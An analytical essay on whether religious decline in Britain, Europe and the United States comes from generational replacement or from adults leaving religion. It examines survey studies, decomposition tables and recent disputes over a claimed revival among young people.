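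A researcher can check for changing memories by following one birth cohort through repeated surveys. The share of people born in the 1950s who grew up with a religion shouldn't change much once they are adults, apart from the effects of migration and death. If the reported share falls, people are probably revising their accounts of childhood. Asking parents while their children still live at home is better, because it doesn't rely on distant memories. In Pew's 2025 survey, 43 percent of parents said their children attended services at least monthly, whereas 68 percent of all adults in the 2023–24 study remembered doing so as children. A difference this large is unlikely to be entirely an error of memory, although parents and children may not remember attendance in the same way.

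### Replacement and leaving in the same person

A girl from a Catholic family who stops believing at 15 and first answers a survey at 20 counts towards cohort replacement, although she also left the Church.

Of every 100 Americans under 30, about 16 became nones by giving up a religion before they were 18. Another 11 or so left at 18 or later, and 18 grew up without a religion and still have none. All 45 belong to a cohort that is replacing a more religious one, and 27 of them left the religion they grew up in. At most about 11 defected as adults, and the number is lower if some of them left at 18 or 19 and are counted as adolescents. Many of the 18 raised without a religion may have parents or grandparents who had one.

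## Religious decline in Britain, Europe and other countries

Alasdair Crockett and David Voas concluded that religious decline in twentieth-century Britain was "overwhelmingly generational in nature", as quoted in *Moving Away from Religion* (2023), a Swiss study that builds on their work. Their two papers, from 2005 and 2006, used British Household Panel Survey data from 1991 to 2001. Older people were more religious because they belonged to earlier cohorts, so there was no reason to expect the young to catch up as they aged. This challenged some sociologists who still explained older people's devotion by their age, such as Andrew Greeley, who wrote in 2003 that religion generally becomes more important to people as they grow older.

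Voas and Chaves reached the same conclusion from a longer series, thirty years of the British Social Attitudes survey, which draws a new random sample each year. Affiliation fell by 20.2 points between 1983 and 2013, and they attribute a slightly larger fall, 21.3 points, to replacement. Churchgoing followed the same pattern. About 30 percent of people born before the First World War went at least monthly, compared with about 7 percent of the youngest adults.

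The gap in belief was just as wide. Of those born between 1905 and 1924, 58.5 percent believed in God, with or without doubts, compared with 17.2 percent of those born in the late 1980s. The survey included questions about belief too rarely to follow each cohort, so these figures don't show whether people's beliefs changed as they aged.

### Adults who left in New Zealand and Canada

Voas and Chaves applied linear decomposition to three other English-speaking countries, including only people born in each country. The table gives their results in percentage points. It omits the share of change due to cohort replacement for Britain, where replacement and change within cohorts have opposite signs.

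| | Years | Observed change | Within cohorts | Replacement | Replacement's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, affiliation | 1983–2013 | −20.2 | +1.2 | −21.3 | |
| Britain, monthly attendance | 1983–2013 | −7.0 | +0.5 | −8.2 | |
| Australia, affiliation | 1971–2011 | −17.3 | −4.2 | −11.8 | 74% |
| Canada, affiliation | 1985–2012 | −13.8 | −6.3 | −8.5 | 57% |
| Canada, monthly attendance of the affiliated | 1985–2012 | −18.9 | −4.5 | −11.5 | 72% |
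| New Zealand, affiliation | 1986–2013 | −27.8 | −13.4 | −14.9 | 53% |

Differences between generations were almost as large in New Zealand as in Britain, at 0.73 points per birth year compared with 0.83. New Zealand's share is lower, at 53 percent, because adults also left religion, at a net rate of about half a point a year. Of every 100 people who lived through all 27 years, about 13 more gave up a religion than took one up. Immigrants can't have caused this, though emigration may have changed who remained.

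In Canada, younger cohorts lost affiliation faster than older ones, so the gap between cohorts widened. Voas and Chaves suggest that either something in those years drove Canadians, especially the young, out of religion, or people always tend to drop their affiliation in early adulthood and then change little. If the second explanation is right, many of the adults who left were finishing a process that began in their teens, and few were middle-aged people changing their minds. We could tell the two apart by checking whether each cohort's losses stop once its members reach their thirties.

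Australian cohorts hardly changed before 2001, and the clearest decline within them appeared in the 2011 census. The regression spreads this late decline over forty years, so its 74 percent estimate of replacement's share is probably too high for recent years and too low for earlier ones.

### Church attendance in 39 countries

A group of European researchers combined five international survey programmes into one dataset, CARPE (Church Attendance and Religious change Pooled European), to follow many cohorts at once. It contains 1,665 surveys from 1973 to 2016, with about 1.8 million respondents.

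The surveys gave respondents different answer options for churchgoing, so the researchers converted each answer into the chance that a person attends in a given week. Someone who goes monthly scores 12/52, or 0.23, while someone who goes every week scores 0.99. This makes the surveys comparable, but a weekly churchgoer who starts going monthly then counts as a large loss. Voas and Chaves used monthly attendance partly to avoid this problem, because someone who goes less often hasn't left.

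Molteni and Biolcati Rinaldi (2022), in *Religious Decline as a Population Dynamic*, used the CARPE dataset to separate cohort replacement from period change in 39 countries. They found that replacement, rather than events affecting everyone, drove the decline in attendance almost everywhere. The decline follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again when few churchgoers remain. Its speed and level differ between countries.

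The large dataset greatly reduces sampling error, but the identification problem remains, so the result still depends on the assumption that ageing has little effect. An average across 39 countries can also hide large differences between them, as the Catholic countries of Western Europe show.

### France and its Catholic neighbours

France is unusually irreligious for a Catholic country. One possible explanation is *laïcité*, the French form of secularism, which the state and many intellectuals interpreted more strictly from the 1980s, partly in response to new religious movements and Islam. If this stricter interpretation drove people from the churches, French adults of all ages should have become less religious in those years, unlike adults in similar countries.

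Stolz, Biolcati and Molteni (2021) tested this idea in *Is France exceptionally irreligious?* by comparing France with seven other Catholic countries. The table shows their decomposition of average attendance, on a scale where 100 means everyone goes every week. The last column adds the two parts as a check on the method.

| | Years | Observed change | Within cohorts | Replacement | Sum of parts |
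|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 1973–2015 | −20.0 | −0.4 | −14.1 | −14.5 |
| Austria | 1986–2016 | −13.0 | +0.5 | −14.6 | −14.1 |
| Belgium | 1973–2016 | −40.0 | −15.3 | −20.8 | −36.1 |
| Ireland | 1973–2014 | −50.0 | −20.7 | −26.1 | −46.8 |
| Italy | 1973–2013 | −20.0 | +11.6 | −20.9 | −9.3 |
| Luxembourg | 1973–2010 | −31.0 | −13.8 | −16.6 | −30.4 |
| Portugal | 1988–2015 | −12.0 | −2.4 | −9.9 | −12.3 |
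| Spain | 1981–2016 | −27.0 | −5.5 | −19.7 | −25.2 |

French cohorts hardly changed, which counts strongly against the *laïcité* explanation. According to people's recollections of how often their parents went to church, French parents had attended less often than parents in comparable countries since at least the 1910s. Stolz and colleagues conclude that France either began to secularize earlier or started from a lower level.

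They also attribute the whole French decline in attendance to cohorts. That claim is too strong, because the two parts of the decomposition add up to 5.5 points less than the observed change. A straight line fits the youngest French cohorts badly because they have nearly converged at a very low level. Some of the missing points may well be due to replacement, but the decomposition can't establish that.

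French affiliation has a different history, falling from about 70 percent in 1997 to about 50 percent in 2015. With steady turnover, about 30 percent of adults are new after eighteen years, so replacement alone could have produced this fall only if the new adults were 67 points less affiliated than the people who died. About 70 percent of the cohort born in the 1920s had a religion, so almost none of the new adults could have had one. Many French adults must therefore have given up their affiliation. The graphs are consistent with this, since younger cohorts began to lose affiliation around 2000 while older ones largely kept theirs. Cohorts diverged similarly in Belgium, Ireland and Portugal, so *laïcité* is an unlikely cause here either.

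In Belgium, Ireland and Luxembourg, change within cohorts accounts for more than 40 percent of the modelled fall in attendance. Yet Stolz and colleagues attribute the decline since 1997 in all these countries almost entirely to cohort replacement, because attendance within cohorts barely changed after that date. If both findings are right, most of the adults who reduced their attendance did so before 1997. A study of Ireland that began in the late 1990s would have missed this earlier change and attributed the decline almost entirely to replacement.

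Italy's result is the hardest to trust. The estimated components add up to less than half of the observed fall, so the 11.6-point rise within cohorts should not be taken literally. Stolz and colleagues attribute the gap to the assumption of linear change, because attendance stopped falling for a time in the 1990s. Some rise within cohorts does seem real, since other research on Italy also found one. Based on the table's figures, replacement was lowering Italian attendance by about half a point a year, so attendance among existing adults would have had to rise by about five points to keep the average steady for ten years.

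### Switzerland from two kinds of survey

Switzerland has both repeated cross-sectional surveys and a long panel. Using the cross-sections, *Generations of declining faith* (Stolz and Senn, 2021) found that each cohort went to church less than the one before, and that attendance within each cohort then stayed roughly the same. Daily prayer fell from 43 percent in 1988 to 14 percent in 2018, also largely through cohort replacement, with a slight decline within cohorts.

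Affiliation again followed a different pattern, falling from over 95 percent in 1987 to under 70 percent in 2015, and cohort replacement explains only a limited part of the decline. All the cohorts had similar levels of affiliation in 1987, but the levels differed widely by 2015 because younger people had left faster than older ones.

*Moving Away from Religion* used the Swiss Household Panel, which followed individuals from 1999 to 2018, to compare each person's answers with their own earlier ones. Among people born in 1979 or later, the odds of having no religion rose by about 22 percent with each year of age. Among those born in 1928 or earlier, they rose by about 9 percent. These figures are large because the method uses only people whose affiliation changed at some point. A second model, which covered everyone, found that the odds rose by just under 3 percent a year. From the survey's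 average of 14 percent without a religion, that is an increase of about a third of a percentage point a year.

The panel supports the finding that individual defection contributed to religious decline in Switzerland alongside cohort replacement. But it included people from age 14, so much of the rapid change in the youngest cohort may have come from teenagers and people leaving home. The same problem affects the results on churchgoing, where the odds of attending monthly fell by about a third with each year of age in the youngest cohort but by only 3 percent in the cohort born from 1969 to 1978.

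The analysis of churchgoing also included only people who called themselves Protestant or Catholic in every interview. This excluded anyone who left the church altogether, so the analysis probably understates the decline.

### The 1990s and the end of communism

During the 1990s, religiosity appeared to rise within every cohort in several parts of Europe, which cohort replacement can't explain. Voas and Doebler, in *Secularization in Europe* (2011), compared the 1990, 1999 and 2008 rounds of the European Values Study. They combined four measures: monthly attendance, the importance of God, the importance of religion, and whether people called themselves religious. Western Europe had large gaps between cohorts and almost no change within them, as expected. In Northern and Southern Europe, religiosity rose in all cohorts between 1990 and 1999, but some of that rise had disappeared by 2008.

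In the south, the rise came entirely from Portugal, and Voas and Doebler suspect a fault in the sampling. Some of the changes were too large to believe. In one cohort born in the 1960s, the share who said religion was important in their lives rose from 38 to 83 percent in nine years.

The northern rise is harder to dismiss, because it appeared in Denmark, Finland, Iceland and Sweden, on every measure except attendance. Voas and Doebler considered three causes besides faulty data but did not settle on an explanation. If ageing were the cause, there should have been another rise between 1999 and 2008, but there wasn't. The samples contained too few non-Christian immigrants to account for the difference. A religious revival is possible, but they knew of no other evidence for one in Scandinavia. The 1981 results matched those from 1990, so if only one survey round is faulty, it seems more likely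 to be 1999.

A real revival is much more plausible in the formerly communist countries. Communist governments had restricted religion, and people could practise it openly after 1989. The economic hardship that followed may also have drawn people to it. Voas and Doebler found that religiosity generally rose there between surveys, although younger people in most of these countries remained less religious than older ones. Some of the rise may come from people admitting to a faith they had previously hidden.

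The two findings fit together if the gaps between cohorts date from before 1989. People who grew up before communism were more religious than those who grew up under it, and both groups could become more religious after 1989. Cohort replacement would then pull the average down once the rebound ended, as Voas and Doebler expect. Their forecast depends on the young staying less religious than their elders, but in Serbia, Kosovo, Montenegro and Macedonia younger people scored higher on the importance of God, perhaps because religion had become tied to national identity during the conflicts over the break-up of Yugoslavia.

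The choice of measure matters more in Eastern Europe than elsewhere. Orthodox churches place less weight on weekly attendance than the Catholic Church does, so low attendance is weaker evidence of secularization in Russia than in Spain. Voas and Doebler cite a finding that people in Russia, Belarus and Ukraine went to church more often than they had at age 12, while people in Catholic Lithuania went less often.

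States can also cause adult defection directly. Stolz and colleagues note that the East German regime forced many people to leave their church. In Austria, church scandals and the church tax seem to have prompted adults of very different ages to leave.

### Fuzzy fidelity and the order of decline

In a 2009 article, *The Rise and Fall of Fuzzy Fidelity in Europe*, Voas described the "fuzzy" Europeans between the devout and the secular. They might call themselves Lutheran and want a church funeral, but they seldom pray or think about God. Voas scored people's religiosity from their affiliation, attendance and prayer, whether they described themselves as religious, and how important religion was to them. According to Voas and Doebler, the fall in religiosity from the early to the late twentieth century was remarkably similar across countries, although the most religious countries were changing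 slightly faster.

The fuzzy group can grow and then shrink without any change in the underlying process. Suppose in each generation 30 percent of religious people's children become fuzzy, 30 percent of fuzzy people's children become secular, and the rest copy their parents.

| Generation | Religious, % | Fuzzy, % | Secular, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| Third | 49 | 42 | 9 |
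| Fourth | 34 | 44 | 22 |
| Fifth | 24 | 41 | 35 |
| Sixth | 17 | 36 | 47 |

A survey that measured only affiliation would show no decline in the second generation, because fuzzy people still name a religion. By the fourth generation, the fuzzy share is about to fall, though an observer might think a looser kind of faith had replaced the old one.

People can be only loosely attached to the denomination they report. The number of Presbyterians in the Australian census jumped after the form added check-boxes, and Voas and Chaves inferred that a quarter of those who ticked the Presbyterian box would not have written the word themselves.

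In a model published in *Nature Communications* in 2025, religious attendance falls first, then the importance people give to religion, and finally affiliation. Stolz and Senn found a similar order in Switzerland, where churchgoing declined first, then belief, then affiliation. They suggest that people give up the most time-consuming part of religion first. Belief fell along with affiliation, which counts against the popular idea that Europeans left the churches but kept their faith.

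Canada fits the first and last stages. People born from 1925 to 1934 began to attend church less often but kept their religious identity. Those born around the Second World War attended less and also began to give up that identity. Among people born since 1955 who still have a religion, attendance hardly varies by birth year, and further decline has come from people giving up their affiliation.

That levelling off could easily mislead. If 80 of 100 people in one cohort have a religion and 16 go to church, a fifth of the affiliated attend. If 60 of 100 in the next cohort have a religion and 12 go to church, the share is still a fifth, although churchgoing has fallen by a quarter.

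The order could also result partly from the survey questions. Attending church every week takes far more commitment than naming a religion. If devotion faded evenly from one cohort to the next, people would stop attending weekly long before they stopped ticking "Catholic". The three stages would then appear even if decline were a single gradual process. They would still help to predict which measure will fall next, but they would be less useful for explaining why.

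Post-communist Europe is a more serious difficulty for the sequence. East Germans who left their church under pressure gave up affiliation first, regardless of what they still believed. Low attendance in an Orthodox country may be an old custom rather than an early stage of decline, and several countries became more religious after 1989. The sequence seems most plausible where people were free to leave religion at their own pace.

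### Claims of revival among young Britons

In April 2025 the Bible Society, a Christian charity, published *The Quiet Revival*, a report based on YouGov surveys from 2018 and 2024. According to Christian Today's *YouGov to repeat 'Quiet Revival' study amid scrutiny*, the surveys showed that the share of adults in England and Wales who were Christians and went to church monthly rose from 8 to 12 percent. Among 18- to 24-year-olds, the share appeared to rise from 4 to 16 percent.

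About a tenth of adults are new after six years, so cohort replacement could raise churchgoing by four points only if the rate among new adults were 40 points higher than among the people who died. The report put the rate among young adults at only 16 percent, so most of the supposed new churchgoers must have been people who were already adults in 2018. Voas objected that "literally millions" of them would have had to go unnoticed.

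Better surveys, which select people at random instead of using an opt-in online panel as YouGov did, found no such rise. Pew Research Center's *Has there been a Christian revival among young adults in the U.K.?* (2026) reports from the Labour Force Survey that the share of 18- to 34-year-olds in Britain who called themselves Christian fell from 37 percent in early 2018 to 28 percent in summer 2025. In the much smaller British Social Attitudes survey, Pew found that 8 percent of this age group were Christian churchgoers in 2018 and 6 percent in 2024. A two-point difference could easily be chance in a sample of several hundred young adults, but a fourfold rise would almost certainly have shown up.

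The Bible Society withdrew its "Quiet Revival" report on 26 March 2026. Its chief executive, Williams (2026), said in *Bible Society withdraws its "Quiet Revival" report* that YouGov had told the society the 2024 sample was faulty. Baptist Times' *Quiet Revival report withdrawn* says the sample was faulty because YouGov had not properly applied its fraud checks and some respondents were not genuine.

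Fraudulent responses distort estimates most when researchers measure something rare. If 6 percent of young adults actually go to church, but a tenth of a survey's young adult respondents are fake and half of those claim to go, the survey will show 10.4 percent. A larger sample will not correct the error.

Even accurate survey data can wrongly suggest a religious revival among the youngest adults. In 1990, Southern Europeans born in the 1970s seemed to attend church more than those born in the 1960s. The younger group were 18 to 20 at the time, and many probably still lived with their parents. Voas and Doebler found that by 1999 their apparent lead had turned into a marked decline.

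The Bible Society told Church Times that YouGov would repeat the survey with about 13,000 people and that other companies would run random-sample surveys, with results expected in autumn 2026. In May the society was still confident that interest in Christianity had grown, according to Evangelical Times' *Quiet Revival data flawed, but Bible Society still confident* (2026). Interest could grow without an increase in churchgoing, so that claim needs separate evidence.

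## Religious decline and its pause in the United States

According to the secularization thesis, modern societies tend to become less religious. For decades, critics of the thesis pointed to the United States, which was modern and stayed religious. Voas and Chaves think the American case no longer counts against the thesis. They argue that American religion has been declining for decades, slowly and from a high level, because, as in Britain, each cohort is less religious than the one before.

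The share of Americans who said they had no religion rose from 3 percent in 1957 to 20 percent in 2012. The share who never attend services doubled from 13 percent in 1990 to 26 percent in 2014. Yet churchgoing fell so slowly that researchers disagreed for years about whether it was falling.

### A revival that hid the effect of replacement

Voas and Chaves mostly measure strong affiliation. In the General Social Survey, people who name a religion then say whether their attachment to it is strong or "not very strong". About one in ten answer "somewhat strong" without being offered that choice, and Voas and Chaves count them as strong. They prefer this measure because until recently nearly all Americans named a religion, including many who had little to do with it. Among people with a weak affiliation, 8 percent go to services every week, compared with 2 percent of people with no affiliation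 and 51 percent of the strongly affiliated.

The table gives their results for people born in the United States, in percentage points.

| | Years | Observed change | Within cohorts | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong affiliation | 1974–2014 | −5.6 | +12.3 | −18.1 |
| Strong affiliation | 1988–2014 | −7.7 | +2.3 | −11.2 |
| Monthly attendance | 1973–2014 | −9.3 | +4.9 | −14.7 |
| Monthly attendance | 1988–2014 | −9.2 | +0.2 | −9.1 |
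| No doubts that God exists | 1988–2014 | −7.6 | −0.2 | −7.9 |

Over the full period, replacement alone would have cut strong affiliation by 18.1 points and monthly attendance by 14.7 points. Both fell by less than this because they rose within cohorts during the 1980s. That rise had largely ended by 1988, and replacement accounts for nearly all of the fall in attendance since then.

During the 1980s revival, strong affiliation rose by about ten points in every cohort, including people who were already middle-aged in the 1960s. Voas and Chaves suggest that the revival may mainly have brought back people who had lapsed in the 1960s and 1970s, but we would then expect the largest rise among people who were young in those decades. A cultural shift that affected everyone seems at least as likely.

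The differences between cohorts are large among Black Americans too. Of those born before 1925, 83 percent had a strong affiliation, compared with 40 percent of those born since 1985.

### Intense and moderate religion

Schnabel and Bock agree that Americans are becoming less religious on average, but think only moderate religion is shrinking. They use five signs of intense religion: strong affiliation, praying several times a day, attending services several times a week, believing the Bible is literally true, and belonging to an evangelical denomination. After they allowed for the unusual Reagan years, frequent prayer and evangelical membership rose between the start of each series and 2016, while strong affiliation and frequent attendance showed no significant trend. Only belief in a literal Bible declined, and that decline disappeared when they included immigrants, whom Voas and Chaves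 had left out.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Immigrants can keep the national share of biblical literalists steady while people born in the United States become less likely to hold the belief. Someone who goes to church every Sunday counts as a regular churchgoer for Voas and Chaves, but not as an intense one for Schnabel and Bock, who require more frequent attendance. Monthly attendance can therefore fall while intense attendance holds steady.

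The findings on strong affiliation are harder to reconcile, because both sides use this measure. Schnabel and Bock estimate that the odds of having a strong affiliation fell by about 0.2 percent a year, which would lower a share of 45 percent to 43 percent over four decades. The result narrowly missed statistical significance, so a small decline remains possible.

*Explaining Why More Americans Have No Religious Preference* (Hout and Fischer 2014) provides some support for Schnabel and Bock. Between 1987 and 2012, as nones increased by about 14 points, the share with a strong affiliation fell by only three points and the share with a weaker one fell by 11. But Hout and Fischer counted "somewhat strong" as weaker, while Voas and Chaves counted it as strong, and their measure fell by 7.7 points over nearly the same years. The samples also differ, but some of the dispute seems to be about how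 to classify people who are "somewhat strong".

Suppose that of 100 adults, 40 are intensely religious, 52 are moderately religious and 8 have no religion. Twenty-five years later, the numbers are 38, 42 and 20. The intensely religious have hardly changed as a share of the population, but they have grown from 43 to 48 percent of religious people. Churches could seem more devout even though fewer people belong to them.

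The share of intense believers can stay steady even if generations differ. Schnabel and Bock suggest that higher fertility among intensely religious people, or immigration, could make up for people who leave. If higher fertility were enough, younger cohorts would be as strongly religious as older ones, but Voas and Chaves find that they are less strongly affiliated. Immigration could still make up some of the difference, as it does for belief in a literal Bible.

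### Politics and the rise of the nones

Hout and Fischer attribute much of the rise in nones to a political backlash. From the 1980s, churches became closely associated with conservative positions on abortion, sex and family life. Hout and Fischer argue that liberals and moderates who rarely went to church then stopped identifying with one.

The increase was largest among liberals. Between 1987 and 2012, the share with no religion rose by 18 points in that group, 11 among moderates and three among conservatives. By 2012, 36 percent of liberals had no religion, compared with 7 percent of conservatives. Smith, Cooperman and colleagues (2025), in *Decline of Christianity in the U.S. Has Slowed, May Have Leveled Off*, report a similar difference in Pew's surveys. The Christian share of liberals fell from 62 percent in 2007 to 37 percent in 2023–24, while among conservatives it fell from 89 to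 82 percent.

Belief changed much less than affiliation. Hout and Fischer found that the share of adults who had no doubts that God exists was 64 percent in 1988 and 61 percent in 2012. Most of the new nones still believed in God or a higher power. They conclude that Americans were leaving organised religion for reasons other than lost faith. This conclusion is reasonable for the period they studied, but belief may also be declining, though more slowly, for the same generational reasons. Voas and Chaves report that in 2014, 45 percent of adults aged 18 to 30 had no doubts about God, compared with 68 percent of those aged 65 and over.

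A link between liberal politics and having no religion could also arise because people who leave religion become more liberal. To test the direction of causation, Hout and Fischer used the General Social Survey panels that began in 2006 and 2008. They compared what people said about religion when they called themselves liberal with what the same people said when they called themselves moderate.

Moving from moderate to liberal doubled the odds of having no religion, and moving from moderate to conservative halved them. For example, among people born between 1966 and 1975 who grew up with a religion, seldom go to services and called themselves liberal in at least one interview, the model predicts that 44 percent have no religion when they are liberal, 29 percent when they are moderate and 17 percent when they are conservative.

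Comparing people with themselves over time rules out explanations based on fixed differences, such as a strict childhood. But new friends might make someone who moves to a big city both more liberal and less attached to religion. The comparison also uses measures of politics and religion from the same interview, so it can't establish which changed first. Some of the changes may have been temporary. Hout (2017), in *Religious Ambivalence, Liminality, and the Increase of No Religious Preference*, found that many people who report no religion in one interview name one in another.

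The panels show what happens when a person's politics change, whereas the backlash theory is mainly about people who were already liberal and who left religion when the churches' public image changed. The results make it more believable that politics affects religious identity, but they don't show how many people left for political reasons between 1987 and 2012.

Hout and Fischer also estimated that nones rose by an average of 4.1 points within each cohort, less than a third of the 12.8-point rise in the whole population. The rest came from cohort replacement. Politics may also have contributed to that part of the rise, because replacement includes anyone who left a church for political reasons before adulthood.

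Hout and Fischer tried to explain the differences between cohorts using three kinds of change in each cohort's average views. Acceptance of premarital sex, homosexuality and marijuana predicted the rise in nones best, followed by the view that children should learn to think for themselves rather than obey. Rejecting God and the Bible added almost nothing to the prediction. Together the three measures accounted for nearly all the differences between cohorts that remained after adjusting for characteristics such as education and marriage.

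The close match is limited evidence because all three measures rose from older cohorts to younger ones, as many other things did, so it could easily be a coincidence. The measures followed birth year so closely that Hout and Fischer could not separate their effects from those of birth year with an ordinary regression, and had to use a model with stronger assumptions. The panel results are better evidence that politics matters, because they compare the same people at different times.

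### Why Pew finds decline in every cohort

Voas and Chaves found little change within American cohorts after 1988. Using Pew surveys, Smith and colleagues found that every cohort became less religious between 2007 and 2023–24 on several measures, including daily prayer and affiliation. The findings could differ because the studies used different measures, because they covered different years, or because Pew changed how it conducted its surveys.

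The choice of measure explains much of the disagreement about affiliation. Voas and Chaves acknowledge that the share of people with any religion has fallen within every cohort since 1990, especially the younger ones. But they decomposed strong affiliation, and most people who became nones had been only weakly affiliated. If a man who used to call himself a "not very strong" Methodist now says he has no religion, he has left religion by Pew's measure, but his change doesn't affect Voas and Chaves's measure.

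The choice of years matters more for attendance. Voas and Chaves fitted one line to the period from 1988 to 2014, which could hide a decline that began late. Smith (2025) reports in *Religion Holds Steady in America* that attendance fell between 2007 and 2014 in the two youngest cohorts. In 2007, 52 percent of people born from 1985 to 1989 and 49 percent of those born from 1977 to 1984 went to services monthly. Pew interviewed everyone by telephone in both years, so a change of method can't explain the fall.

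Leaving home might explain some of the decline, since the younger of the two groups was about 18 to 22 in 2007. But the older group was already in its twenties, so at least some of the decline came from adults.

The third possibility is the change of method. After two telephone surveys, Pew conducted its 2023–24 study mainly online and on paper, and only 925 of the 36,908 respondents took part by phone. If people are less likely to say they are religious on a web form than to an interviewer, every cohort would appear to become less religious at once. Pew ran a separate telephone survey alongside the new one to check for this. Smith says that attendance can't be compared directly with earlier years because of the change, but considers the questions on affiliation, belief in God and prayer the best for comparison.

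We can use the speed test to see whether the decline began before the change of method. In the table, we assume that 1.7 percent of adults are replaced each year. We estimate the difference between new adults and people who die from the gaps Pew found in 2023–24 between people aged 18 to 24 and those aged 74 and over, which were 30 points for affiliation and 31 for daily prayer. All changes are in percentage points.

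| | Observed, 2007–14 | Expected from replacement | Observed, 2014 to 2023–24 | Expected from replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a religion | −6 | −3.5 | −8 | −4.5 |
| Prays daily | −3 | −3.6 | −11 | −4.7 |

Religious affiliation fell faster than cohort replacement alone could explain in both periods, including the years when Pew surveyed only by telephone. Hout and Fischer found a similar pattern in the General Social Survey, so some adults almost certainly gave up their affiliation.

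Replacement could explain the whole decline in prayer before 2014, but less than half of the decline afterwards, when the survey method changed. Adults may have started to pray less after 2014, or they may report less prayer when no interviewer is present. Smith considers the prayer question among the most comparable across methods, which favours a real change in behaviour, but the change of method could still account for part of the decline.

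Even surveys that use similar methods can give different results. In Pew's large 2023–24 study, 38 percent of adults said religion was very important in their lives, compared with 42 percent in its smaller annual surveys in both 2023 and 2024. Comparing the 2020 annual survey with the 2023–24 study shows a fall of seven points, but more than half of that fall may come from differences between the surveys.

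### The pause since 2020

The long decline seems to have stopped around 2020, at least for now. The figures in the table come from Pew Research Center's report *Religion Remains Stable in the U.S., With Mixed Signals for Young Adults* (28 October 2026). The 2007 and 2014 surveys were by telephone.

| | 2007 | 2014 | 2020 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a religion, % | 83 | 77 | 71 | 70 |
| Prays daily, % | 58 | 55 | 48 | 47 |
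| Religion very important, % | 56 | 53 | 45 | 44 |
| Attends at least monthly, % | | | 33 | 34 |

PRRI (2026), an American research organisation, found the same stability in a sample of 40,000 adults. In both 2024 and 2025, 28 percent had no religion and 26 percent went to church every week. Weekly attendance was still below its 2013 level of 31 percent. Although the overall share with no religion held steady, it rose among women under 30 from 40 to 43 percent in a year. Among young men it was 35 percent in 2025.

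One of Pew's measures, the share of people who had attended services in person in the past month, rose sharply from 13 percent in July 2020 to 34 percent in June 2026. In July 2020, early in the pandemic, many people were watching services at home. The share who had either attended in person or watched a service rose only from 41 to 45 percent, so much of the increase probably came from people returning to in-person services.

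Pew's surveys show little change within cohorts since 2020. Smith reports that affiliation went from 84 to 83 percent among the oldest adults between 2020 and 2025, and from 57 to 55 percent among those born from 1995 to 2002. But a halt in adults leaving religion doesn't alone explain why overall affiliation has been stable, because replacement would still have lowered it by about half a point a year if every cohort had stayed the same.

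Religious affiliation averaged 69 percent in Pew's annual surveys from 2020 to 2022 and just under 70 percent from 2024 to 2026. Cohort replacement should have lowered it by about two points over that time. Sampling error may explain some of the gap between the expected and observed figures, but existing adults may also have become slightly more religious. A rise of two or three points would be hard to detect in any single cohort, because each has far fewer respondents than the whole survey. Immigration is unlikely to be the main explanation, since about a quarter of immigrants have no religion, only slightly less than the share of all adults.

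In *Have the Nones hit a ceiling?*, a March 2026 analysis of the General Social Survey, Downey also found that replacement alone doesn't explain the pause. The share of nones in that survey peaked in 2021 and fell in the next two rounds. Downey's model gives each birth year in each survey an underlying tendency to report no religion, and assumes that cohort and period effects change gradually unless the data strongly suggest otherwise.

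In the model, cohort replacement accounts for most of the long-term rise in nones. Successive cohorts became less religious in two waves, one among people born in the 1940s and another that began with people born in the 1960s. The second wave seems to have stopped among people born after 2000. The period effect, which made people in all cohorts more likely to be nones, generally increased from 1990 to 2020 and then levelled off or began to reverse. Religious decline therefore seems to have paused both because new cohorts are no longer less religious than the ones just before them and because existing adults are no longer leaving religion on balance.

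The estimates for recent years are very uncertain. Downey notes that the decline across cohorts could have continued, stopped or reversed after 2000. The model also has no separate age effect, so if people born after 2000 are more likely to have a religion because many still live with their parents, the model will treat this as a lasting feature of their generation. The period part of the result is more reliable because it draws on adults of all ages and is consistent with Pew's totals.

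### Are the youngest adults different?

The strongest evidence for a change among the young comes from Pew's October 2026 report. It found that 41 percent of people born from 2004 to 2008 attend religious services at least monthly, compared with 27 percent of those born from 2000 to 2003. The younger group was also eight or nine points higher on prayer, affiliation and the importance of religion.

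| | Born 2004–08, % | Born 2000–03, % | Born before 2000, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attends at least monthly | 41 | 27 | 33 |
| Prays daily | 34 | 26 | 48 |
| Religion very important | 36 | 27 | 44 |
| Has a religion | 59 | 50 | 71 |

The youngest group includes only 443 people, surveyed in 2025 and 2026, and its margin of error is 5.7 points, which puts its true attendance between about 35 and 46 percent. The range for the next group is about 22 to 32 percent, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. But the margins of error don't account for the possibility that religious young people were easier to reach, perhaps because they were more likely to live at home.

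An earlier Pew survey gives another reason for caution. Smith reports that in 2023–24, only 30 percent of people born from 2003 to 2006 attended monthly. Two years later, the figure was 41 percent for a group born mostly in those same years. If people born from 2004 to 2006 make up three-fifths of the newer group and 30 percent of them still attended monthly, then about 57 percent of those born in 2007 and 2008 would have to attend monthly to bring the average up to 41. It seems more likely that attendance rose among people who were already adults, or that at least one of the surveys was inaccurate.

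The pandemic could have caused a temporary rise. Pew Research Center notes that many national surveys suggest a rebound in religion among the young after the pandemic. The pandemic might also have reduced churchgoing among people now aged 23 to 26, who turned 18 between 2018 and 2021, but their attendance doesn't look unusually low. Their figure is 27 percent, and Christian Today's *Is religion making a comeback among young Americans?* gives Pew's figure for people born in the 1990s as 26 percent, so it is the youngest group that stands out.

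According to Christian Today, 47 percent of men and 35 percent of women in the youngest group attend services monthly, as do 55 percent of Republicans and 31 percent of Democrats in that group. If the group has equal numbers of men and women, the margin of error is about eight points for each and about 11 for the difference between them, so the 12-point difference is only just larger than we might expect from chance. The political difference is larger, but it is in the same direction as among older adults, so by itself it isn't evidence of a new pattern.

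Young adults have attended religious services more often than slightly older adults before, but the difference later reversed. In 2014, people born from 1992 to 1996 were five percentage points more likely to attend monthly than those born from 1984 to 1991. By 2023–24, they were three points less likely. Smith thinks many had followed their parents' habits for a few years after turning 18. Although the survey method changed between the two dates, the comparison is still useful because each survey used the same method for both groups.

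The present 14-point gap is larger, however, and if it shrank by the same eight points, the youngest group would still lead by six. RELEVANT's *Pew*, a magazine article about the report, says that in 2014 people aged 18 to 22 led those aged 23 to 26 by only six points, and that the 2025–26 surveys are the first in which the youngest adults are significantly ahead on all four of Pew's main measures. A lead on all four is harder to explain by young adults going to church with their parents, although family influence could affect the other measures too.

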